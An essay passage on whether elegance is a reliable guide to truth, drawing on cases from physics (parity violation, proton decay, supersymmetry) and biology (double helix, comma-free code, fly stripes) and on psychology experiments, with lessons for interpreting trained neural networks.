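Many astronomers saw the ellipse as a flawed circle. David Fabricius told Kepler in 1607 that it seemed more absurd the more he thought about it, and asked him to keep the circle and add another small one to correct it. The mathematician Peter Crüger was still hoping for a different theory of Mars in 1624. In 1627 Kepler published tables that made his theory easy to check, and the planets appeared where the tables predicted. Crüger wrote in 1629 that the elliptical orbits no longer repelled him. Galileo, however, left ellipses out of his 1632 dialogue on astronomy.

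### The fall of mirror symmetry

Until 1956, most physicists assumed that the laws of nature treat left and right alike, so that the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. The assumption had worked well for gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force that binds atomic nuclei. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang then pointed out that nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

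Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested mirror symmetry with radioactive cobalt. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. If the symmetry held, equal numbers of electrons should have come out in both directions along the axis of spin. Instead, more came out in the direction opposite to the spin. Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum theory, had written in January 1957, before he heard the result, that he would bet a large sum on symmetry.

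Some physicists hoped that a different symmetry, which combines mirror reflection with swapping particles and antiparticles, would hold exactly. An experiment in 1964 showed that it fails too.

### Unification and the lifetime of the proton

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, describes three forces using three separate symmetries. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that these symmetries are parts of one larger symmetry, called SU(5). Its appeal was unification, but it would also explain why electric charge comes in fixed units. In *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, Branahl (2024) accepts such explanations as a physical reason to pursue unified theories, separate from their beauty.

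SU(5) implies that protons eventually decay. Calculations for the minimal version gave an average lifetime of very roughly 10³⁰ or 10³¹ years. Because the lifetime is so long, physicists look for decays by watching an enormous number of protons for a few years. Super-Kamiokande, a huge underground tank of water in Japan, is lined with sensors that would detect the flash from a decay.

Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues reported early results from the tank in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*. They looked for protons decaying into a positron and a pion, and concluded that the lifetime for this decay was at least 1.6 × 10³³ years. With far more data, *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. Its data were equivalent to watching 450,000 tons of water, which contain about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons, for a year. If the lifetime were 10³¹ years, about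 15,000 of those protons would have decayed this way. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) looked for two other kinds of decay and found one candidate for each, which is consistent with background from neutrinos.

Searches for proton decay have ruled out minimal SU(5), a unified theory that physicists admired before they had the data to test it. More complicated unified theories allow longer proton lifetimes and remain possible.

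### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Particles belong to two families, fermions (such as electrons) and bosons (such as photons). Supersymmetry proposes a single symmetry that would give every known particle a partner in the other family, doubling the number of particles. Branahl points out that it can also introduce as many as 105 adjustable numbers. Whether someone finds the idea elegant may therefore depend on whether they care more about symmetry or parsimony.

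Supersymmetry's other attraction is called naturalness. According to Butterfield, the calculated mass of the Higgs boson is the difference between two numbers that agree in their first fourteen digits. Physicists distrust a theory that needs such a coincidence. The partner particles that supersymmetry predicts would cancel most of the large contributions to this mass, but only if the particles were not too heavy. Many physicists therefore hoped that the Large Hadron Collider would produce them.

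The Large Hadron Collider has not produced any of the particles predicted by supersymmetry so far. For scale, the Higgs boson has a mass of 0.125 teraelectronvolts (TeV). *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), a review of results from one of the collider's main detectors, reports searches that excluded gluinos (partners of the gluon) up to 2.35 TeV and top squarks (partners of the top quark) up to 1.45 TeV. *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025), which used another detector and included data from 2022 and 2023, excluded gluinos below 2.25 TeV and squarks up to 1.7 TeV.

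These limits depend on assumptions about the other partners. *Impact of quark flavor violating SUSY on h(125) decays* (2025) notes that the gluino limit disappears if the lightest neutralino, another predicted particle, is heavier than 1.55 TeV. The top squark limit disappears if the neutralino is heavier than only 0.62 TeV. Other assumptions strengthen the limits. Squark searches often treat gluinos as too heavy to matter, but *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) estimates that if gluinos are one to three times as heavy as squarks, the existing data exclude squarks up to masses beyond 2.4 TeV.

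The collider's results have therefore weakened the argument that the partners should be light, though they haven't refuted supersymmetry. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), which European physicists prepared to help plan future research, still describes supersymmetry as one of the soundest explanations. It adds that in the simplest supersymmetric model, the measured mass of the Higgs suggests that top squarks are too heavy for the present collider. Physicists measured that mass only in 2012, so this doesn't make the earlier failure to find the partners a successful prediction of the theory.

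### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

A success rate calculated from the cases above would depend on who chose them. Physicists remember general relativity because it succeeded, but few now remember the vortex atom, a nineteenth-century theory in which atoms were whirling rings in the ether, the substance that supposedly filled space. McAllister quotes the physicist Oliver Lodge, who in 1883 found it so beautiful that "it deserves to be true". John Dalton's belief that atoms combine in the simplest proportions led him to a formula for water that chemists would now write as HO.

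Taste also changes to favor theories that have succeeded. Kepler's contemporaries disliked ellipses, but Kuipers remarks in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?* that people now tend to find them at least as beautiful as circles. Anyone who classified theories by present taste would count the ellipse as a success for beauty, even though it succeeded despite the taste of the time.

Together these effects can make beauty look like a good guide to truth when it is no guide at all. Suppose physicists propose 100 theories they find beautiful and 100 they find plain, and 10 of each turn out to be right. Suppose also that textbooks mention all the successes but only two of the beautiful failures, and that physicists come to see five of the plain successes as beautiful. A reader of those textbooks would count 15 successes among 17 beautiful theories, or 88%, although only 10% of the theories physicists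 originally found beautiful were right.

To count fairly how often beautiful theories succeed, researchers would start from every theory physicists proposed on a subject in a given period, including those they soon dropped. They would take judgements of beauty from letters and reviews written before the decisive measurements, and record which trait the writers admired. They would also need plainer rivals that fitted the known data equally well, because even a 10% success rate for beautiful theories would be useful if the plainer ones succeeded only 2% of the time.

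Physicists work longer on theories they like, which complicates the comparison because those theories get more chances to overcome early problems. Some cases, such as supersymmetry, are also still open and should not be counted as failures just because the first searches found nothing.

### Taste as a record of past success

Dirac thought beauty in an equation mattered more than agreement with experiment. He argued that experiments test a theory together with assumptions about the apparatus and the surroundings, so the assumptions may be to blame for a wrong prediction. If a measurement ever contradicted general relativity, he said, the cause would be some secondary feature and not the theory's principles. The out-of-focus plates from Sobral are a good example. But people can use the same argument to protect any theory they are fond of, as Fabricius did when he asked Kepler to add another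 small circle.

The physicist Steven Weinberg valued inevitability above other kinds of beauty in a theory. For instance, Newton could have written down a different law for how gravity weakens with distance, but in Einstein's theory the law follows from the principles. Weinberg compared a physicist's sense of beauty to a trainer's eye for a racehorse, which comes from seeing which horses win.

McAllister turns this idea into a theory of how taste develops, which he calls the aesthetic induction. A scientific community values each trait in proportion to the success of the theories that have had it. If theories with circles predict well, astronomers come to like circles and expect the next good theory to have them. A single new result hardly changes a long record, so taste lags behind the evidence. McAllister thinks a scientific revolution happens when scientists accept a successful theory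 that offends their taste. By that standard, Kepler was a revolutionary, but Copernicus and Einstein were not, because their theories had more of the traits their colleagues already admired.

The account fits Crüger's change of mind very well, and it also fits the rise and fall of mechanical models in the nineteenth century. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said in 1884 that understanding a subject in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. Physicists gave up that standard when it stopped producing successful theories. In the 1920s, many physicists preferred Erwin Schrödinger's version of quantum mechanics to Werner Heisenberg's because it seemed to let them picture what particles do. The two versions turned out to be logically equivalent, and physicists abandoned the picture.

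McAllister sees little evidence that scientists have yet identified any aesthetic trait that reliably goes with success. He argues that the aesthetic induction is still worth using because it is at least as likely as any other method to find such a trait if one exists, and scientists lose nothing if none does. Fu objects that they can lose a great deal, since mistaken taste can send research in the wrong direction. The long resistance to elliptical orbits supports this objection.

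Fu thinks consistency is one aesthetic trait with a good record, because inconsistent theories have tended to do worse than the consistent ones that replaced them. That seems right, but McAllister counts consistency as an ordinary scientific requirement, not a matter of taste. Consistency also doesn't help researchers choose between a neat theory and a messy one if neither contradicts itself.

Maxwell, the philosopher who argued that scientists must assume nature has no arbitrary exceptions, replaces beauty with unity. He expects physicists' specific ideas about how nature is unified to keep failing, but he expects the general assumption that it is unified to survive because it keeps leading to better theories. His view would explain why physicists did not give up on unification when minimal SU(5) failed, but it gives them little reason to believe any particular unified theory before they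 test it.

### Kuipers's partial defence

Kuipers agrees with McAllister about where taste comes from and connects it with the psychological finding that people often come to like things simply by encountering them repeatedly. He tested this informally on an audience of 30, using the opening sequence of a television series. Of those who had seen it several times, 80% found it particularly beautiful, compared with 40% of the rest. This is only an illustration, since each group had about 15 people and the repeat viewers had chosen to watch the series.

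Kuipers defends beauty with a logical argument. He treats a theory as a list of everything it allows to happen, and the truth as the list of everything that can happen. If everything that can happen has a certain symmetry, a theory that allows only symmetric processes excludes some impossible things that a rival allowing other processes too does not. That is a modest reason to think the first theory is closer to the truth, and Kuipers argues that it is as good a reason as explaining an additional law of nature would be.

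Scientists cannot easily know whether the truth has the symmetry. They can establish a law by repeated observation, but they can only infer the symmetry from the theories that have worked so far, which is much riskier. Kuipers concludes that aesthetic criteria are useful as long as scientists hold them less firmly than empirical ones.

Mirror symmetry had held for three forces, so Pauli had a fair reason to expect it in the fourth. But the expectation still had to be tested, and when Wu's team published evidence against it, physicists quickly accepted the result. Dirac did what Kuipers warns against when he let his dislike of the form of quantum electrodynamics outweigh the theory's extremely accurate predictions.

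### Did beauty lead particle physics astray?

In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that her field had relied too heavily on beauty. New experiments had become slow and expensive, so theorists had little data to choose between ideas and used mathematical beauty and naturalness instead. She wrote that her generation had been "stunningly unsuccessful". Supersymmetry was one of her main examples.

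Butterfield accepts that judgements of beauty depend on history, can be wrong and have no secure connection with truth. But he thinks most physicists know this and use beauty only as a fallible guide (Dirac was an exception), and that Hossenfelder makes them sound more naive than they are. He adds that supersymmetry could be worth studying even if it does not describe nature, because it helps physicists understand the mathematics of their other theories.

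In *Has elegance betrayed physics?*, Wilczek (2018) replies that symmetry is at the core of the Standard Model and helped physicists discover it. For example, in 1964 Murray Gell-Mann used a symmetry to explain hundreds of supposedly elementary particles as combinations of three quarks, and experiments later confirmed that quarks exist. Wilczek also says that unified theories correctly predicted small neutrino masses, although the original minimal SU(5) gave neutrinos no mass. In his view, progress has slowed mainly because the existing theories are so good, and Hossenfelder's real target is the self-satisfaction of theorists who think their ideas no longer need testing.

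Another reply is that naturalness is a physical assumption rather than a matter of taste. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) defends it as the expectation that what happens at one scale should not depend delicately on details at far smaller scales. This expectation has a good record. Engineers, for example, can calculate how water flows through a pipe without knowing about quarks. If this reply is right, the missing particles count against a reasonable physical assumption, and beauty is less to blame than Hossenfelder thinks.

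Branahl largely sides with Hossenfelder, but considers it sensible to prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts. Insisting that a simpler theory must exist is much harder to justify when the current one works and has no simpler rival. Stephen Hawking called the Standard Model "ugly and ad hoc", partly because it contains 24 numbers that nobody can derive, yet physicists have had no simpler alternative for half a century. Branahl thinks the search for one may fail.

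Showing that beauty misled physicists also requires some reason to think that less beautiful ideas would have done better. Branahl mentions theories that add as few new particles as possible and accept less attractive principles in return. Experiments have not supported those theories either.

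## Elegant theories in the history of biology

The laws of physics may be simple, but there is less reason to expect the mechanisms inside living things to be. They arose through natural selection, which preserves whatever helps organisms reproduce, however untidy it is. Trained neural networks have a similar origin, because training preserves changes to the weights that improve the network's score, and no designer tidies up the result. Biology may therefore be a better guide than physics to how far researchers should trust an elegant account of a network. In an interview for the archive Web of Stories, Francis Crick said that nothing in physics or chemistry corresponds to natural selection, and that physicists and mathematicians who move into biology find this hard to appreciate. Crick had started out in physics himself, and he contributed to both a famous success and a famous failure of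 elegant theories in biology.

### The double helix

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA, the molecule that carries genes, consists of two strands wound around each other. Each strand has a backbone on the outside and a sequence of units called bases on the inside. Of the four bases, A always sits opposite T, and G opposite C, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. A cell could copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. Watson recalls in his memoir *The Double Helix* that he and Crick told each other over lunch that such a pretty structure had to exist.

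Watson and Crick had reasons besides elegance to believe in the double helix. The chemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains about as much A as T and about as much G as C, which makes sense if A pairs with T and G with C. X-ray photographs by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling showed the pattern of a helix that repeats every 3.4 nanometres, with a base every 0.34 nanometres. Two earlier models that lacked this support were wrong. In 1951 Watson and Crick built a helix with three strands and the backbones in the middle, but Franklin pointed out that it couldn't hold nearly as much water as DNA does. Linus Pauling, the leading structural chemist of the time, published another three-stranded helix early in 1953.

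The copying mechanism, which was much of the structure's appeal, was still a conjecture. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested it by growing bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen and then moving them to the ordinary form. After one round of copying, all the DNA had an intermediate density. After two, half was intermediate and half was light, as expected if every new molecule contains one old strand and one new one. By about 1980, X-ray studies of DNA crystals were precise enough to locate individual atoms.

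Watson and Crick did not insist on fitting every measurement. Today in Science History quotes Crick recalling that one X-ray measurement had misled researchers, and that Watson distrusted any theory that fitted all the data, since some data were bound to be wrong. This resembles Dirac's excuse for beautiful theories, but the reasoning was safer here because several independent kinds of evidence supported the double helix.

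### The comma-free code

Cells build proteins from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, joined in an order that the bases specify. Pairs of bases could specify only 4 × 4 = 16 amino acids. Triplets could specify 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, far more than cells need. Triplets also have nothing separating them, so a cell that started reading one base too late would misread everything that followed.

Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, a note for an informal club of scientists, offered one solution to both problems. They published it more widely the following year. They supposed that only some triplets are words, meaning that they stand for an amino acid, and that any misaligned triplet is nonsense. Words must also be able to follow one another in any order. These conditions limit the number of words:

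- The four triplets with three identical letters, such as AAA, cannot be words. Two in a row would give AAAAAA, which contains AAA in misaligned positions too.
- Another 36 triplets have exactly two letters the same. They form 12 groups of three, such as AAC, ACA and CAA. If AAC is a word, then AACAAC contains the other two in misaligned positions, so each group can supply only one word. That gives at most 12.
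- The remaining 24 triplets have three different letters. They form eight groups, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, and the same argument gives at most eight words.

The total is 0 + 12 + 8 = 20.

Crick and colleagues also showed that a code can reach this limit. In one such code, the letters are ordered A, C, G, U (U replaces T in RNA, the working copy that cells use to build proteins). A triplet is a word if its second letter comes later in the order than its first, and its third letter comes no later than its second. Exactly 20 triplets qualify. For example, AGC and CUG are words, but the misaligned triplets in AGCCUG, GCC and CCU, are not. A triplet that starts one base late always breaks the first condition, and one that starts two bases late always breaks the second.

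The biologist Sydney Brenner, who worked on the code with Crick, told Goldstein that "20 became the magic number" and that people assumed any theory that produced it had to have some truth in it (*On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*, 2018). MacKay's argument about flexible hypotheses helps to explain why. A code with several triplets for the same amino acid could encode almost any number of amino acids up to 64. A comma-free code with as many triplets as possible would encode exactly 20, so its match with the actual number counts in its favour.

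But theorists knew the number 20 before they started and looked for schemes that would produce it. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes an earlier scheme by George Gamow and Martynas Yčas, in which the order of the three bases makes no difference. Four combinations have all three bases the same, 12 have two the same and four have all different, which again makes 20. Even the list of amino acids was uncertain at first. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, Watson and Crick had compiled it from confused information in the biochemical literature.

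Crick and colleagues were cautious about their idea. They mentioned a simpler way to keep triplets aligned, by reading them in order from one end. They set it aside only because they had no evidence either way. They concluded that their code might have some biological importance, but "in any case it makes a nice problem". Crick later wrote that the code might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter".

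One experiment refuted the comma-free code. Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961), in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, used an extract of bacteria that could still make protein. They added radioactive amino acids and artificial RNA containing only U, then measured how much radioactivity ended up in protein. For the amino acid phenylalanine, the count rose from 44 to 39,800 per minute per milligram of protein. RNA containing only A or only C had no such effect on phenylalanine, and the U-only RNA had little effect on 17 other amino acids.

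Nirenberg and Matthaei did not yet know how many Us specify phenylalanine. But a long run of Us reads the same from every starting point, so in a comma-free code no word of two or more letters can consist only of Us. Later experiments showed that 61 of the 64 triplets specify amino acids and the other three mark the end of a protein. Cells keep the triplets aligned by starting at a particular place and moving along three bases at a time, much like the option Crick and colleagues had set aside.

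The real code tolerates errors better than the elegant one would have. Similar triplets often specify the same amino acid or chemically similar ones, and Scientific American's *Evolution Encoded* describes how this limits the damage from errors. In a comma-free code, with its 44 meaningless triplets, many small mutations would have produced nonsense. Crick later suggested that the assignment of triplets was largely a "frozen accident" that had become too harmful to change. Hayes notes in *Ode to the Code* that people have always resisted this idea because it makes the key to life seem arbitrary. He adds that a few organisms use slightly different codes, so selection may have had some chance to improve the code.

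In his memoir *What Mad Pursuit*, Crick called it "very rash to use simplicity and elegance as a guide in biological research". The comma-free code supports that warning when elegance is used to decide what to believe. Using it to decide what to investigate did little harm in this case, because the theory was specific enough that an experiment could contradict it.

### Stripes in the fruit fly

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed how chemicals could form a regular pattern in tissue that starts out almost uniform. The best-known version needs two chemicals. An activator speeds up its own production and that of an inhibitor, which slows the activator down and spreads faster. Where chance supplies a little extra activator, its concentration grows into a peak. The inhibitor spreads outwards from the peak and stops others from forming nearby, so peaks end up at regular distances. Two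 equations describe the process along a line:

∂a/∂t = f(a, h) + D_a ∂²a/∂x²

∂h/∂t = g(a, h) + D_h ∂²h/∂x²

Here a and h are the concentrations of activator and inhibitor at position x and time t. The functions f and g give the rates at which reactions produce or remove each chemical, and D_a and D_h measure how fast the chemicals spread. A pattern forms only if D_h is sufficiently larger than D_a. The same equations can produce two stripes or twenty, depending on the length of the tissue.

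In the first hours of a fruit fly's development, a gene called *even-skipped* becomes active in seven regular stripes, which help lay out the segments of the body. Pacific Standard's *Eye on the Fly* recounts how the theorists Hans Meinhardt and Stuart Kauffman proposed Turing-style explanations for patterns like this. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, who led the search for the genes that control fly development, expected to find such a mechanism. Some mutations changed the pattern across the whole embryo. But she and others also found mutations that affected a single stripe, which is hard to explain if one process makes all the stripes.

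Biologists then discovered that *even-skipped* has several control regions, separate stretches of DNA that turn the gene on in different places. Five of these regions produce the seven stripes, three making one stripe each and two making two each. When researchers attached the region for the second stripe to a different gene, that gene became active only in that stripe. *Cellular resolution models for even skipped regulation in the entire Drosophila embryo* describes the accepted minimal mechanism for this stripe. The proteins Bicoid and Hunchback activate the gene over a broad area, while Giant blocks it in front of the stripe and Krüppel blocks it behind. Other stripes depend on other combinations of proteins. *How to make stripes* finds that three more striped genes also get most of their pattern from stripe-specific regions.

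Michael Akam (1989), a specialist in insect development, titled his commentary on these discoveries *Making stripes inelegantly*. He later recalled Nüsslein-Volhard saying that Meinhardt's models had misled them for years. The stripes' regularity had never been strong evidence for a Turing mechanism, because any mechanism that makes seven regular stripes would explain it equally well. The single-stripe mutations were much better evidence, for the same reason that researchers learn more about a network by ablating parts of it than by looking at its outputs.

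Other insects make their segments in a simpler way. *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades* (Diaz-Cuadros, Pourquié and El-Sherif, 2021) describes how the flour beetle uses *even-skipped* and two other genes as a clock. The genes become active in turn, in a repeating cycle, and each cycle adds two segments at the growing end of the embryo. Vertebrates also use a clock, though with mostly different genes, and form one segment per cycle. Biologists think that adding segments one after another is the older method in insects, and that flies evolved a way to make them nearly all at once.

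Akam now thinks fly biologists were unfairly negative about mathematical models. He suspects that an older repeating process underlies the stripe-by-stripe controls, though it may not be a Turing mechanism. In other tissues, the evidence for Turing's idea has become much stronger. Theorists applied it to the formation of fingers and toes in 1979, but most biologists soon rejected it. In 2012, Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues removed a series of genes from mouse embryos, and the paws developed more digits that were thinner and closer together, which is what a Turing mechanism with a shorter spacing would produce. Two years later, a group led by James Sharpe identified a set of interacting molecules that could produce the pattern.

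Biologists first wrongly expected Turing's theory to explain pattern formation in the fly, then wrongly took its failure there as a reason to doubt it elsewhere. An elegant mechanism can operate in one tissue but not in another that looks just as regular.

### Tinkering and the bias towards symmetry

Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, explains why biological mechanisms are so often inelegant. A good engineer, working from a plan with materials and tools made for the job, gets close to the best that current technology allows. Jacob compares natural selection to a tinkerer who has no plan and uses whatever is lying around. He calls organisms "a patchwork of odd sets pieced together when and where opportunities arose". Lungs, for instance, began in fish that lived in stagnant water, swallowed air and absorbed some oxygen through the oesophagus. Fish with a larger oesophageal surface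 did better, and pouches of the oesophagus gradually became lungs. Tinkerers also tend to reach different solutions to the same problem. Human and octopus eyes work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point away from the light in humans and towards it in octopuses.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that evolution nevertheless has a strong tendency to produce simple forms. Mutations are random changes to a set of instructions, and far more sets of instructions lead to simple results than to complicated ones. They compare this to a monkey at a keyboard with M keys. If the monkey types digits directly, its chance of producing a particular sequence of 1,000 is 1 in M^1000. But if a computer runs what it types as a program, then 21 keystrokes are enough for an instruction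 to print "01" 500 times, and the chance of typing those is 1 in M^21. For many systems of this kind, they expect the probability of a form p to obey

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) is an estimate of the form's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants for the system.

They tested the idea with simulated genomes that specify square tiles and which sides stick together. The tiles assemble into shapes, and selection favoured all shapes made of 16 tiles equally. There are 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetric are about one in a million of these, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Selection cannot explain this, because all 16-tile shapes were equally fit, so the symmetric ones took over more often because they arose much more often.

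Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern in nature. Among 34,287 protein complexes (larger structures assembled from proteins), simple and symmetric arrangements were by far the most common. For short RNA molecules, they generated random sequences, calculated how each would fold, and compared the shapes with a database of natural RNA. Shapes that were common among the random sequences also tended to be common in nature, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two frequencies.

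Most of this evidence concerns molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the same bias in a computer model of branching, animal-like figures, but says that clear evidence from the development of real organisms will be harder to get. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston and colleagues agree that complex and asymmetric structures are common at every scale and that selection often favours them. They expect early forms to be simpler than later ones, because rare, complicated variants that work better take time to arise.

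This can be reconciled with Jacob's view. Jacob thought that constraints matter more in simple objects and history matters more in complex ones, so one would expect more symmetry in a cluster of six proteins than in a brain. Johnston and colleagues also explain only why simple forms are common, and a simple form can have a complicated mechanism. Seven regular stripes can be described in a few words, but the fly makes them with five control regions and a different mixture of proteins for each. The bias towards simplicity would give a biologist some reason to expect regular stripes, but much less reason to expect a single mechanism behind them.

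### How far the comparison with networks goes

Trained networks resemble organisms in that nobody plans their mechanisms and one component may do several jobs. Johnston and colleagues point out another similarity, that networks with random weights also tend to compute simple functions. Language models have something like an evolutionary history too. Companies usually train them on a large body of text, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The later stages modify a network that already works, so old mechanisms may survive under new ones.

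But training differs considerably from mutation. Mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs, whereas training calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights together. Engineers can also penalize large weights or many active neurons. Evolution has no such general penalty, although extra parts can use up an organism's energy. An organism must also grow from its genes and stay alive while it does so. A network has no such stage because it uses its weights directly.

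Researchers can also record every activation in a network, change any weight, and retrain it from different random starting points to see whether the same mechanism appears each time. Biologists cannot study organisms this way, and they have only one history of life on Earth to examine. Retraining is cheap for a small network, but the largest language models cost far too much to retrain just to check an explanation.

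## Surveys and experiments on how people judge neat explanations

Wolfgang Pauli was ready to bet on mirror symmetry, and biologists took a code with exactly 20 words seriously before anyone had tested it. These cases show that elegance can convince experts, but not how often it does or which traits convince them. Sociologists have surveyed large numbers of scientists about beauty as a guide to truth. Psychologists have given people explanations that differ in one respect and recorded which they prefer.

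### What scientists believe about beauty

In 2021 the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan and his team surveyed nearly 3,500 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the UK and the US. *Aesthetic experiences and flourishing in science* (Jacobi, Varga and Vaidyanathan, 2022) describes the sample as representative. Vaidyanathan reports in *Beauty in Science* that 27% agreed that beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth and 34% disagreed. Only 23% thought elegant theories were more likely to be correct than inelegant ones, while 39% disagreed. Nearly four in ten took neither side on each question.

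Physicists were more favourable to beauty than biologists, though most of them didn't endorse it as a guide either. 70% of them rejected Dirac's view that beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment, and 9% agreed with it. The team also interviewed 215 scientists. *A beautiful quest* reports that most scientists treat beauty as provisionally useful, and see it as neither a reliable guide nor a liability.

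Physicists and biologists may have meant different things by beauty when they answered. According to *Beauty is truth*, a report from the think tank Theos, physicists more often associated beauty with symmetry and simplicity, and biologists with complexity. So a biologist who agrees that beauty points to truth might be defending explanations that a physicist would call messy.

Surveys can show what scientists believe about their own judgement, but people often don't know what sways them. A physicist could sincerely reject beauty as a guide and still check an elegant result less carefully than an ugly one. Experiments can detect this influence, although most have tested students and members of the public.

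### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked university students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. Disease A causes both symptoms, disease B causes only the first, and disease C causes only the second, so the alien could have A alone or B and C together. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% said A was the more satisfying explanation. Some said this was because it was "prettier".

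That answer makes sense if the diseases are equally common. Suppose each affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and having one doesn't change the chance of having another. Then three or four aliens should have both B and C, and A alone is 15 times as likely.

In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was and varied the numbers. In one version, out of 750 aliens, A affected 50, B affected 250 and C affected 220. About 73 aliens should then have both B and C (250 × 220 / 750), which makes the pair more likely than A, but 61% of the students chose A. Even when the pair was ten times as likely as A, 39% chose A.

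Lombrozo estimated that, before considering the numbers, the students behaved as if the single disease were about four times as probable as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). They then took the numbers into account roughly as Bayes' theorem recommends.

A third experiment showed 108 other students the test results of individual aliens and gave them no totals. The simple explanation's head start shrank to about two to one. But some students who chose A when it was the less likely explanation also overestimated how common it was. A affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair was twice as likely as A, students who chose A estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. Lombrozo thinks that committing to the simple explanation distorted their estimates, because the error appeared only when that explanation was improbable. An interpretability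 researcher who settles early on a one-part mechanism might also remember the experiments as more favourable to it than they were.

Most of the preference disappeared once students no longer had to work out the probability of having two diseases. When Lombrozo stated that about 73 aliens had both B and C, only 17% chose A, compared with 61% before. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much smaller effect, and 46% still chose A. The students seem to have relied on simplicity instead of calculating the probability. Most of them could have calculated it, since 69% of those in the second experiment solved a similar problem when it was presented as math.

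The participants were students reasoning about invented diseases with nothing at stake, so the factor of four may not carry over to researchers. The effect of stating the numbers is more useful. A team choosing between two explanations of the message filter can see which predicts better by comparing their scores, 90% and 99%. But nobody knows the chance that the filter contains a hidden second mechanism, and the experiments suggest that people rely on simplicity most when they don't know such probabilities.

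### Symmetry in quick sums

Symmetry can make an answer look correct even in arithmetic. In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) asked people to decide quickly whether additions shown with patterns instead of numerals were correct. People accepted more of the additions when the patterns were symmetric.

In the experiment by Reber and colleagues, people accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect additions when the patterns were symmetric, so symmetry made them readier to say yes without making them more accurate. If symmetric patterns were simply easier to count, people would have accepted more of the correct additions and rejected more of the incorrect ones. The experiment tested decisions made under time pressure, whereas researchers usually have time to check an explanation. The result is therefore most relevant to the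 first impression that determines whether someone checks at all.

### Details that explain nothing

Irrelevant details can also make people find an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short accounts of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that was irrelevant to both explanations.

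Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the results. All groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was added.

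The effect also occurs outside neuroscience. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested 259 people on explanations from six sciences, adding irrelevant details from a more fundamental science or about smaller parts. One item was about why male lizards bob their heads more when other males are near. The bad explanation was roughly that head-bobbing is common in the mating season, and the added detail was that aggressive behaviour goes with high testosterone.

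Participants rated explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. Those with lower-level detail averaged 1.26 and those without it 1.04. The quality of the explanation made over five times as much difference, with good ones averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. The added detail lowered ratings in social science. When Hopkins and colleagues analysed the other five sciences separately, only psychology showed a statistically clear effect. Among participants recruited online, the detail raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and helped good ones far less.

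Mechanistic interpretability may be especially prone to this bias because nearly all its explanations refer to smaller parts. Suppose a team says the filter blocked a message because its "danger feature" was active, but the team labeled the feature that way only because it is active when the filter blocks messages. The explanation restates the decision in terms of a component, but it could easily be mistaken for a mechanism. It would become informative if the team showed what activates the feature, or that ablating it stops the blocking.

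### How well the effect replicates

Psychologists have repeated the neuroscience experiments many times, with mixed results. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than one who didn't about 57% of the time.

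Bennett and McLaughlin also found signs of publication bias. Studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, so the true average effect could be smaller. The results varied so much that they would expect a new study to find an effect anywhere from −0.22, a reversal, to 0.72. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors.

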